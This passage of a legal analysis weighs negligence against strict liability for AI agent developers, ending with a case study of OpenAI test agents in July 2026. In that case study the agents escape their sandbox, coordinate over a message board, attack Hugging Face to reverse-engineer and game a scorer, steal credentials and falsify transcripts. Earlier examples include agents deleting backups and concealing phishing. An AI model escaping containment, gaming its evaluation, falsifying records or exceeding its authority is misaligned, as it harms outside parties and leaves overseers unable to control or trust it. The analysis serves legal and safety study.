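The other safeguards are much less definite. For checks during a run, Yao asks for "proportionate grounding at foreseeable high-risk transitions", which leaves open what counts as proportionate, foreseeable and high-risk. A confirmation gate must come before any "financially material" action. An agent's promise of 24,000 francs for a Davos sponsorship clearly qualifies, but a $300 hotel booking might be material to a student and not to a bank. A user's waiver of the gate must also be proportionate to the risk. Jurors would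 have to decide all of this, probably with the same instincts they use to decide what is "reasonable".

Yao could remove these qualifications, but the standard would then have the weaknesses of a rule. A gate that nobody reads would pass, and an agent would have to ask before buying even a stamp. It seems better to keep the qualifications and accept that the standard is a form of reasonable care with a narrower scope. A developer would still know which four things to build, and could prepare more easily for an argument about whether a gate worked well enough than for one about everything the company might have done.

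Choi suggests compiling a list of the worst practices instead. The Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do this for cybersecurity. Developers who disagree about the best way to supervise an agent may still agree that nobody should give it the power to erase a live database and all its backups with one command. Such a list would leave many cases undecided, but it would give developers fair warning about the clearest ones.

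### Ways to make the duty more specific

Legislatures, standards bodies and companies are already adding detail to the standard. Some of that detail would define care in court, so meeting or breaking a requirement could settle whether the developer was careless, but most of it would only be evidence for the jury to consider.

| Source | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a negligence claim |
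|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, voluntary | Informs |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mostly informs |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mostly informs |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Mostly informs |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; minimum internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Informs |
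| AI AGENT Act | Federal bill | Could define some precautions |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill | Would create a separate federal claim |
| Safe harbours | Exist for some other products; Ball proposes one for AI | Define care in the defendant's favour |

Among technical standards, the best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Choi finds it too vague to settle much. It lists broad aims such as safety, fairness and explainability, but by its own account experts have no agreed ways to measure them, and it leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, is more formal, and companies can be certified under it. But its requirements cover how a company manages AI risks, so a company could have an excellent process on paper and still release an agent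 that deletes backups.

Hurwitz and Lu expect such documents to reach juries mainly through expert witnesses. Judges often let experts rely on a standard if the experts explain how it applies to the case, and exclude those who merely mention one. Courts handled X-rays similarly in the 1890s. Doctors feared that jurors would trust the images too much, and judges admitted the images with an expert to explain them.

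A standard can matter even if it appears after the accident. A 2027 standard requiring delayed deletion might help the customer show that the developer could have built in a delay in 2026, though not that every careful developer was doing so. The type of claim matters too. In 2023 Pennsylvania's highest court confirmed that a manufacturer cannot defend a product's design by showing that it complied with industry standards. A developer sued there for both negligence and defective design might be able to show the jury its certificate on the negligence claim but not on the design claim.

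The California, New York and Illinois statutes require large developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Illinois will also require annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state. These laws specify what a company must disclose more than how safe its agent must be, because the company writes its own framework. They also focus on catastrophes, so they don't cover most cases where an agent loses files or makes a bad payment.

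A published framework can still be useful evidence. Hurwitz and Lu found that a company's departure from its own safety practice can count against it if the departure increased the risk. If a developer had promised to test every release for unauthorised deletions and had skipped the test, jurors could hear about it. The promise itself would usually become a legal duty only if a victim showed that someone had relied on it or that it had made matters worse. Because broken promises can be used against them, companies have a reason to promise little, and auditors and regulators would have to counteract that.

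The White House accord is voluntary, so breaking it would not be negligence in itself. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These standards may affect court cases most by changing what is normal. If Jaeger is right about jurors, a developer without a control that all six companies had adopted would look much more careless to them than it does today.

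*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the AI AGENT Act, a federal bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced that year. The bill would require consumer agents to have documented, revocable authorisation of limited scope from their users, and to keep records of their actions. NIST would identify technical standards for how agents deal with online platforms. The bill does not set a general duty of care, but if it passed, a user whose agent spent money outside its authorisation could argue that the violation was negligence per se. Shambaugh would have more difficulty making that argument, because the authorisation rules seem designed to protect users and not the people whom agents write about.

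The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let victims sue developers under federal law for defective design and inadequate warnings. Courts mostly decide such claims by asking what was reasonable, so the act would give victims another way to seek compensation without making the duty much clearer. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

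Safe harbours come closest to the certainty that critics want, but their strength varies. Hurwitz and Lu describe statutes under which a company that met a standard is presumed not liable, but the victim can rebut the presumption, as plaintiffs suing Toyota did in Texas. Other statutes make compliance effectively conclusive in a narrow field. Federal regulation can have a similar effect by overriding state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, so the Supreme Court barred a claim that the car should have had a particular one. Courts rarely infer this kind of protection unless Congress or the regulator has made its intention clear.

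The European Union's AI Act presumes that a company complies with it if the company follows officially recognised standards, but this doesn't automatically protect the company from a negligence claim in a national court.

A conclusive safe harbour would give immunity to a developer with a useless gate if the standard did not require the gate to work. That risk is greater if the industry writes the standard, and greater still if a legislature grants the immunity before the standard exists. For now, a rebuttable presumption would be better. Developers could rely on the standard in ordinary cases, but a victim could still defeat the presumption with evidence that the company knew its gate did not work.

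The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars that produces the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by the law professor Mark Geistfeld. Its principles will not be binding, but courts may adopt them. Jaeger quotes Geistfeld as writing that reasonable care is the leading example of a tort rule "largely determined by folk law", meaning the ideas about legal duties that jurors bring with them. Clearer principles would help judges decide which cases to send to a jury, but they would change verdicts less unless judges also told jurors more about what "reasonable" means.

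## The objection that the standard is too lenient

Some victims would receive no compensation even if developers knew exactly what reasonable care required. A developer that took reasonable care owes them nothing, careless developers may be hard to catch, and courts ignore some kinds of loss altogether. Critics also argue that negligence law does too little to limit the amount of risky activity, or to deter disasters that a company could never pay for. They propose stricter rules, which solve some of these problems better than others.

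### When nobody was careless

In the backup example, an effective confirmation gate lowers the yearly chance of a disastrous deletion from 2% to 0.5%. A developer with a thousand such customers should still expect five of these losses a year, or $15 million. If reasonable care required only the gate, the developer pays none of it. Under Diamantis's test, the maker of a system that beats the benchmark owes nothing even for a fatal malfunction.

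Negligence law treats the victims of careful drivers and surgeons in the same way, so the standard gives AI developers no special treatment. But a developer profits from every agent it sells and could add the expected cost of accidents to the price. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, and argues for treating frontier AI similarly. Tilley's claim that people owe each other human attention also leads to strict liability, even where using a machine was reasonable.

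David Vladeck made an early proposal of this kind in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which dealt mainly with driverless cars. If a car crashed and nobody could explain why, its manufacturer would pay without any finding of fault. Vladeck argued that manufacturers can spread the cost through their prices, and that litigating over a fault nobody can find is wasteful.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go further for physical injuries. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for every injury arising from the use of an AI system, under a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. A schedule would fix the amounts, including those for pain and suffering, and officials rather than juries would decide claims. In return, victims would give up their claims under state tort law.

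Logue sets three conditions for such a scheme. The company must be the party that can most cheaply prevent the harm, and it must change its behavior when it has to pay. Consumers must have little reason to protect themselves, which is often true because health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products. The remaining risk must be insurable, so accidents must be mostly independent of each other. Financial advice doesn't meet the last condition, because a falling market hurts all investors at once. Logue would therefore keep fault-based rules for bad advice but apply strict liability when an AI system carries out a transaction wrongly.

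This is a good answer for someone injured by a careful company's robotaxi. It does nothing for the customer who lost the backups, since nobody was physically hurt. It could also be worse for the victims of a reckless company, who might have won more from a jury than the schedule allows. Abraham and Sharkey also argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every kind of AI harm, though tort law has moved towards uniform standards for centuries.

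### Losses that don't count

Negligence law usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses, and it limits claims for emotional harm. This leaves what Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human seller would be liable for fraud, but the agent isn't a legal person, and the developer generally has no duty to protect strangers from financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares this to a stock trader's parrot that escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice can't sue the trader, and the defrauded customer has no better claim under present negligence law.

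Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. This has some precedent in a 2023 case, in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud, although the loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty to guard against financial harm from behaviour that violates users' clear safety expectations. That might help Heyneman, since few people expect an agent to commit them to paying $31,000 while they are asleep.

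### Carelessness behind closed doors

A victim who has suffered the right kind of loss still has to show what the developer did wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, say that AI companies often disclose very little about their testing, safety measures and internal governance. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. The victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

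Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help these victims. Proof that the agent stole identities would be enough to get the case to a jury, because theft is a serious crime when a human commits it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, and would lose if the jury could not decide whether it had been.

Victims would also depend less on expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or used to and may still own shares. Outside testers depend on those companies for access. A victim who obtains the internal documents may therefore still struggle to find someone willing to explain them in court.

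Plaintiffs who don't need to prove carelessness may not look for it, which is a drawback because lawsuits have often exposed dangerous corporate decisions. Ramakrishnan expects many to look anyway, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. In *Raine*, for instance, the parents allege that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of safety staff. Ramakrishnan also thinks it is unfair to make victims with strong claims bear extra costs so that the public can learn more.

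The victim also has to prove causation. If a developer skipped a test, this means showing that the test would have revealed the problem and changed what the developer did. Weil considers this a reason for strict liability, because nobody can trace the path from a missing test to a particular output. But courts already relax this requirement in similar cases. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Together with the remedies for missing logs, such presumptions answer much of the complaint about secrecy. They help less if a model gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, since that is not a clear malfunction.

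### Strict liability with a human benchmark

A bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly, *H 8052* (2026), would make a developer liable, however careful it was, if its AI system injured someone through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in an adult human of sound mind. If the wrong depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the one the court would infer in a person who acted similarly. The bill does not apply to defamation, so it would not help Shambaugh sue over the damage to his reputation.

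In the backup example, a careful technician would have checked whose files they were, so the developer would be liable even if it had installed an excellent gate. But the developer would not be strictly liable if the conduct resulted from the negligence of the user or of another company that had modified the system. If the jury thought the firm had been careless in letting an agent delete its customers' data, the customer could bring only ordinary negligence claims against the firm and the developer.

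The bill could also make the law more lenient. A developer would have an "absolute defense", even against a common-law claim, if its system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Suppose a developer releases a self-driving car knowing that a software fault makes it brake as slowly as a human driver would, although it could easily stop sooner. The car then hits a child whom no human driver could have avoided. The developer's carelessness caused the injury, but the human standard would protect the developer from liability. The Rhode Island General Assembly's earlier bill, *H 5224* (2025), avoided this problem by making the human standard a defence only to strict liability. That bill was also narrower in scope, covering only the largest models and injuries to non-users.

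TechNet (2026), a technology industry association, opposed the 2026 bill, arguing that a general-purpose model has no clear human equivalent. This baseline problem doesn't affect the phishing example, where the agent's conduct is plainly criminal, but it makes the bill hard to apply to an assistant that runs a household.

### Europe's rule on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, uses a test of safety instead of a human benchmark. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A maker is liable if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and causes harm of a kind the directive covers, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and, if the maker refuses, presume that the product was defective.

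The directive is less strict than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, so a business that lost its backups could not. Individuals can claim for lost data, such as family photographs, only if they did not use it for professional purposes. Heyneman's purely financial loss would not be covered either. Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Claims outside the directive depend largely on national law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but, as Kierans and colleagues note, abandoned it in early 2025.

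### How much of a risky activity

TechNet also argued that developers would have no reason to invest in safety if they were liable no matter how careful they were. The backup example shows why this is usually wrong. The table gives yearly figures for one firm, on the assumption that reasonable care requires the gate.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the gate | $0 | $20,000 |
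| Expected loss of backups | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence | At least $45,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $60,000 | $35,000 |

The developer saves money by installing the gate under either rule. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $15,000 in accident losses, which can determine whether the developer sells the agent at all. Suppose the agent is worth $30,000 a year to the firm and the developer can charge that much. Under negligence, the developer sells the agent and earns $10,000 after paying for the gate, but under strict liability it would also pay for the accidents and lose $5,000, so it doesn't sell. If nobody else benefits from the agent, strict liability gives the better result, because the gate and the accidents together cost $35,000, which is more than the agent is worth.

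Economists call this the difference between the level of care and the level of activity. Weil argues that courts examine only the level of care. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to examine AI developers just as narrowly, asking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have built the system.

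Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In a 1951 case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, an English judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without substantial risk. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

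This reply is convincing if the model is so dangerous that nobody should release it, but weaker for ordinary products. A jury might well condemn the release of an agent that often steals identities, but it would be very unlikely to condemn the sale of a storage agent whose costs exceed its benefits by $5,000 a year. Strict liability would discourage that sale without anyone having to decide that it was unreasonable.

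### When the whole industry is careless

Courts can find an entire industry careless, as Learned Hand said in *The T.J. Hooper*, but they must identify a better precaution it could have taken. If no developer knows how to make an agent reliable, each can follow the best available practice and still sell a dangerous product.

Strict liability gives developers more reason than negligence does to look for better safeguards. With a thousand customers and an effective gate, the remaining losses are $15 million a year, and a strictly liable developer would gain by spending up to that amount on a new safeguard that prevented them. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard would save nothing in damages, and its new safeguard might later raise the standard it has to meet. It might still invest to protect its reputation or attract customers, but people outside the market, such as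 the firm's customer, have less influence over it.

### Harm larger than the company

Strict liability works less well if an accident could bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in harm. The company can choose between three safety programmes. The last column shows each programme's cost plus the company's expected loss of assets under strict liability.

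| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But the basic programme is the cheapest for the company under strict liability, because the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it has.

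A negligence rule can lead a company to take more care. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, a company that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe, which is cheaper than adopting the basic programme and remaining liable. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive would be too small. Even if courts required that programme, it would cost $200 million, while the company could take no precautions and expect to lose only $100 million.

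Compulsory insurance could change this calculation. If the insurer checked the company's precautions and set the premium accordingly, the comprehensive programme would become the cheapest once the company and its insurer together had more than about $37.5 billion at stake. That is less than a fifth of the possible harm, so even incomplete cover could make a large difference. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes requiring cover that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A company without this cover could not train or deploy the system, so the decision would also require the agreement of an insurer, which would be more cautious.

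Insurers may not offer enough cover. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that damages in the hundreds of billions may push the limits of insurability. Products that rely on the same model may also fail together. The nuclear industry faced a similar problem, and in the United States the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped its liability at the amount of insurance available. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

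### Charging for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the legal system or bankrupts everyone responsible. Weil therefore proposes making companies pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might deceive patients into taking part. Injured patients could sue for their injuries, and the deception would also be evidence that the system would act against people's interests.

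Weil gives a formula for one victim's punitive damages, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, judged from what the company should have known when it trained or released the system. Cₚ is this victim's ordinary compensation, and Cₜ is the total expected harm for which victims could collect damages. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and Eₐ is the average of Eₚ across all the injuries.

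Suppose the release carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, so that N is $100 million. If one patient suffered $1 million of the $10 million in compensable harm, and the link to the catastrophic risk was average, the patient would receive

$100 million × (1/10) × 1 = $10 million

in addition to compensation. If precautions against this injury did only half as much as average to reduce the catastrophic risk, the punitive award would be $5 million.

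The award depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would multiply the award by ten. Weil suggests estimating the risk with tests of dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but acknowledges that more work is needed. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Legislation is therefore a more likely route than a court decision.

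The proposal also works badly if warnings are unlikely to precede a catastrophe. Companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil accepts both points and would address the second by giving heavy weight in the formula to the link between the two risks.

### Benefits to people who don't pay for them

So far, the storage agent has benefited only the firm that bought it. Suppose it also saves other people $10,000 a year, perhaps by freeing storage and making cloud computing cheaper. The agent is now worth $40,000 in total and costs $35,000, including accidents, so it does more good than harm. But the developer can still charge only $30,000, so it will sell the agent under negligence but not under strict liability.

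Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that strict liability forces a company to pay for all the harm it causes, although it cannot charge for all the good it does. The gap between the good done and the money earned is likely to be large for general-purpose models, which people use in so many ways. A model that answers questions about safe doses of medicine might prevent many poisonings, but its developer would earn little from each answer. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the information for self-harm, it would probably train the model to refuse too often.

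Defenders of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise useful activities separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would solve the problem, because a developer would receive a general grant whether or not its model answered the question about medicine, and so would have the same incentive to refuse. To change that incentive, a subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answer, which would be very hard to administer.

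General-purpose models also make misuse harder to predict. It would seem excessive to hold a developer strictly liable if someone learned to program from its model and then stole cryptocurrency, or if a university carelessly retrained the model for medical diagnosis and harmed a patient. Strict liability limited to "abnormally dangerous" abilities would avoid some of these results, but courts would have to decide which abilities qualified. The ability to find software flaws, for instance, can help both attackers and defenders.

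These examples are strong objections to making developers liable for everything their models contribute to, but weaker objections to the Rhode Island bills, which exclude deliberate misuse by users and many mistakes by companies that modify a model. Under the bills, a developer would also not be liable for a plausible but wrong diagnosis if a competent doctor could have made it. Ramakrishnan is open to a limited form of strict product liability for gross malfunctions, but notes that it would not cover some important cases that negligence already covers, such as a model that escapes during internal use or is stolen because of poor security.

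### When liability discourages investigation

Both negligence and strict liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. A test that reveals a serious problem may help a victim prove causation and lead to punitive damages if the developer releases the model anyway. Makers of drugs and cars have the same incentive, but regulators require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI because society relies on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

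Liability can even make a riskier form of release more attractive. If a company runs a model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used it in an attack, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, the company would at least risk a finding that publishing the model was careless, and strict liability would remove that deterrent.

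Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation, citing research on nuclear security which found that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. Both accounts can be right, because records help a developer that fixes the problems it finds but hurt one that releases the model anyway. A developer that expects bad results and doesn't want to delay a release therefore has the most to gain from not testing.

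Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages for companies that failed to investigate and disclose harm or to employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors might be personally liable if their company had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. That would spread good practice through a careless industry, but it would do nothing if every developer had omitted the precaution. The threat of further damages also wouldn't necessarily restrain a company already facing bankruptcy, which might take even greater risks to try to earn enough to survive.

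For these reasons, Ramakrishnan concludes that frontier AI needs regulation before harm occurs, and that independent experts or officials should have the legal power to check what developers investigate and how they respond. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better foundation, but now considers that position outdated because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

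## Applying the tests to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running the test as a safety precaution, to find out how dangerous its models were. Most proposals for a reasonable-agent standard are written for cases with a product, a customer and a user who gives instructions. This test had none of these, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

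### What happened

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran it in a sandbox designed to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from doing high-risk hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage in the attack, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards did the rest.

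Agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused accounts at other companies. OpenAI says that its own customers' data was unaffected.

The independent evaluator METR sent investigators to OpenAI for six days to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack partly to a test that accidentally included some unsolvable tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

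Most of what the public knows about these events comes from OpenAI. METR read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that it says are often unreliable, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except in the cases it points out.

### Judging the agents

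A company that hires human security testers normally tells them which systems they may attack. A reasonable tester who found an exercise impossible would report that it was broken, and breaking into another company to learn how the exercise was marked would be a crime. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. But a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, quotes an agent that refused to take part because it thought another agent's uploads were malicious.

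The agents' conduct therefore falls short of a careful human's, and Ramakrishnan's baseline problem hardly arises. Under the malfunction doctrine, Hugging Face could take a negligence claim to a jury by proving only that the attack happened. But the agents' failure is weak evidence of whether OpenAI took due care, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack their practice targets. OpenAI used a sandbox because it could not be sure how the models would behave, so a jury would mainly have to decide whether the sandbox was good enough.

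It would also be hard to judge the agents one at a time. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and posted them for the others, and different agents later used them. Some agents contributed only a small step that might look harmless on its own. A court could avoid judging each agent separately by treating everything they did as part of one test that OpenAI ran.

Diamantis's test requires a rate, and there is no good one for this attack. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were probably between 1% and 4% of the total. But they were 58% of the agents that used the message board. They also shared methods and stolen passwords, so they were not independent, and a court could just as well count a single attack. No one seems to have figures on how often human security testers attack outsiders. If they almost never do, any of these rates would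 be too high.

### A gate with nobody to ask

Yao's standard first requires classifying the attack. If the agents' goal was to get a passing score, breaking into Hugging Face to study the scorer was a means to that goal, and the attack was joint planning. If their goal was to exploit a particular flaw, cheating the scorer was a new aim, and the attack was drift. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for drift, but through product liability, which covers commercial sellers. OpenAI had not sold the prototype to anyone, so Hugging Face would probably have to prove carelessness in either case.

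The attack affected a third party and had legal consequences, so Yao's standard would require confirmation first. There was no user to confirm it, and nobody at OpenAI could have consented on Hugging Face's behalf, so any such request should have been refused. A confirmation gate in an internal test should therefore block by default any action outside the test's written plan.

Before the test, a committee could stand in for the user by approving the plan. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that a 2025 agreement with California already required OpenAI to have an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. During the test, a second AI model could stand in for the user by comparing the agents' actions with the plan. OpenAI already used such a reviewer in Codex, but the agents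 in this test ran without it. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails in its products would have detected that the attack was unsafe.

OpenAI had a reason to leave safeguards off, since a reviewer that blocked hacking would spoil a test of hacking. That reason doesn't apply to a reviewer that ignores attacks on the practice target and raises an alarm when an agent tries to access anything else. Someone would have to respond to the alarm, and that person would need the authority to stop the test and instructions to do so when in doubt.

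Yao's transparency requirement also has to be adapted, because there was no user to mislead about sources or confidence. The people who needed information were OpenAI's own managers. Responders had traced suspicious activity to the agents' message board in late June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know of the board or understand why it mattered. They were much like a user who approves a command without knowing what it will do.

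Logging worked fairly well, since investigators could reconstruct the attack from the logs. But the agents studied how to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. A tamper-evident log therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, which is harder than usual in a test of hacking.

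### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI's report gives a jury a good deal of evidence about foreseeability. In the following table, the "package service" is an internal system that supplied the agents with software. The agents had previously used it to escape the sandbox.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board and had reached the internet against the rules | Testing continued |
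| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

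The first three warnings came before the attack. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company, so the fact that different people received the warnings would not help OpenAI much.

Another escape through the package service was foreseeable, even if the particular flaw was not, because the agents had already got through the same service in May and in June. OpenAI's best defence is that it fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents then found one that nobody knew about. But negligence depends on whether a reasonable developer would have expected this kind of accident, and in the gasoline case that Rane describes, liability did not require anyone to predict the rat.

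The warnings change the result under Hand's formula, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an attack on an outsider would do $20 million of harm, and OpenAI could prevent it by pausing tests for another two weeks to seal the sandbox, at a cost of $1 million. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above 5%. Before May, a careful developer might have estimated a lower chance. It is hard to see how one could have done so on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system.

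It is uncertain how burdensome containment would have been, but OpenAI's later conduct suggests that some was feasible. On 20 July it initially cut off outgoing network access for all work in the affected environment and blocked the agents from the package service. In September, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), it went further and paused the training of its most capable models for about six days. But a company may accept burdens in an emergency that would be excessive as routine. American courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove earlier carelessness, though they may allow them as evidence that a precaution was feasible.

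OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Jurors are not supposed to use hindsight, but they wouldn't need it to consider alerts that OpenAI received before the attack.

The attack came from tests that OpenAI launched after 7 July, so stopping the June test would not have prevented it unless OpenAI had also delayed the later ones. Hugging Face would have a stronger argument on causation if it challenged the decision to resume testing. It would then have to show that a reasonable review would have taken longer than two days, or would have led OpenAI to put a second barrier behind the package service.

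Hugging Face would also have to prove a loss that negligence law compensates. Replacing passwords and rebuilding servers costs money, but a court might class this as purely financial loss. The claim could therefore fail on damage, even though there is a strong argument, on OpenAI's own account, that OpenAI was careless to resume the tests so soon.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. "Foreseeable" is a term from negligence law, but the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes instead. Florida's June lawsuit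 about ChatGPT does include a negligence claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

These claims suit a state that was not itself hacked. California wants a court order to change how OpenAI operates. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also seeks OpenAI's gains from the conduct and $2,500 for each violation. California doesn't have to show that Hugging Face suffered a loss that negligence law recognises. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure tests and constant monitoring.

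Reasonableness could still matter in the case, because under California law a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. A judge may therefore have to weigh the danger of the tests against their usefulness. But a ruling for the state would not decide what standard of care OpenAI owed to Hugging Face.

California's most damaging allegation may be that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc lists other alleged targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. If the state proves that some of these incidents happened before July, they would make the attack on Hugging Face easier to foresee, while later ones could only show that the problem continued. Headwaters Wire also reports an allegation that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring its own safety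 policy called for. Jurors in a negligence case could count such a failure against the company.

The two sides also describe the discovery differently. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI reports that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it then told Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already read Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in three days earlier. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but on both accounts the attack was over before the company knew about it.

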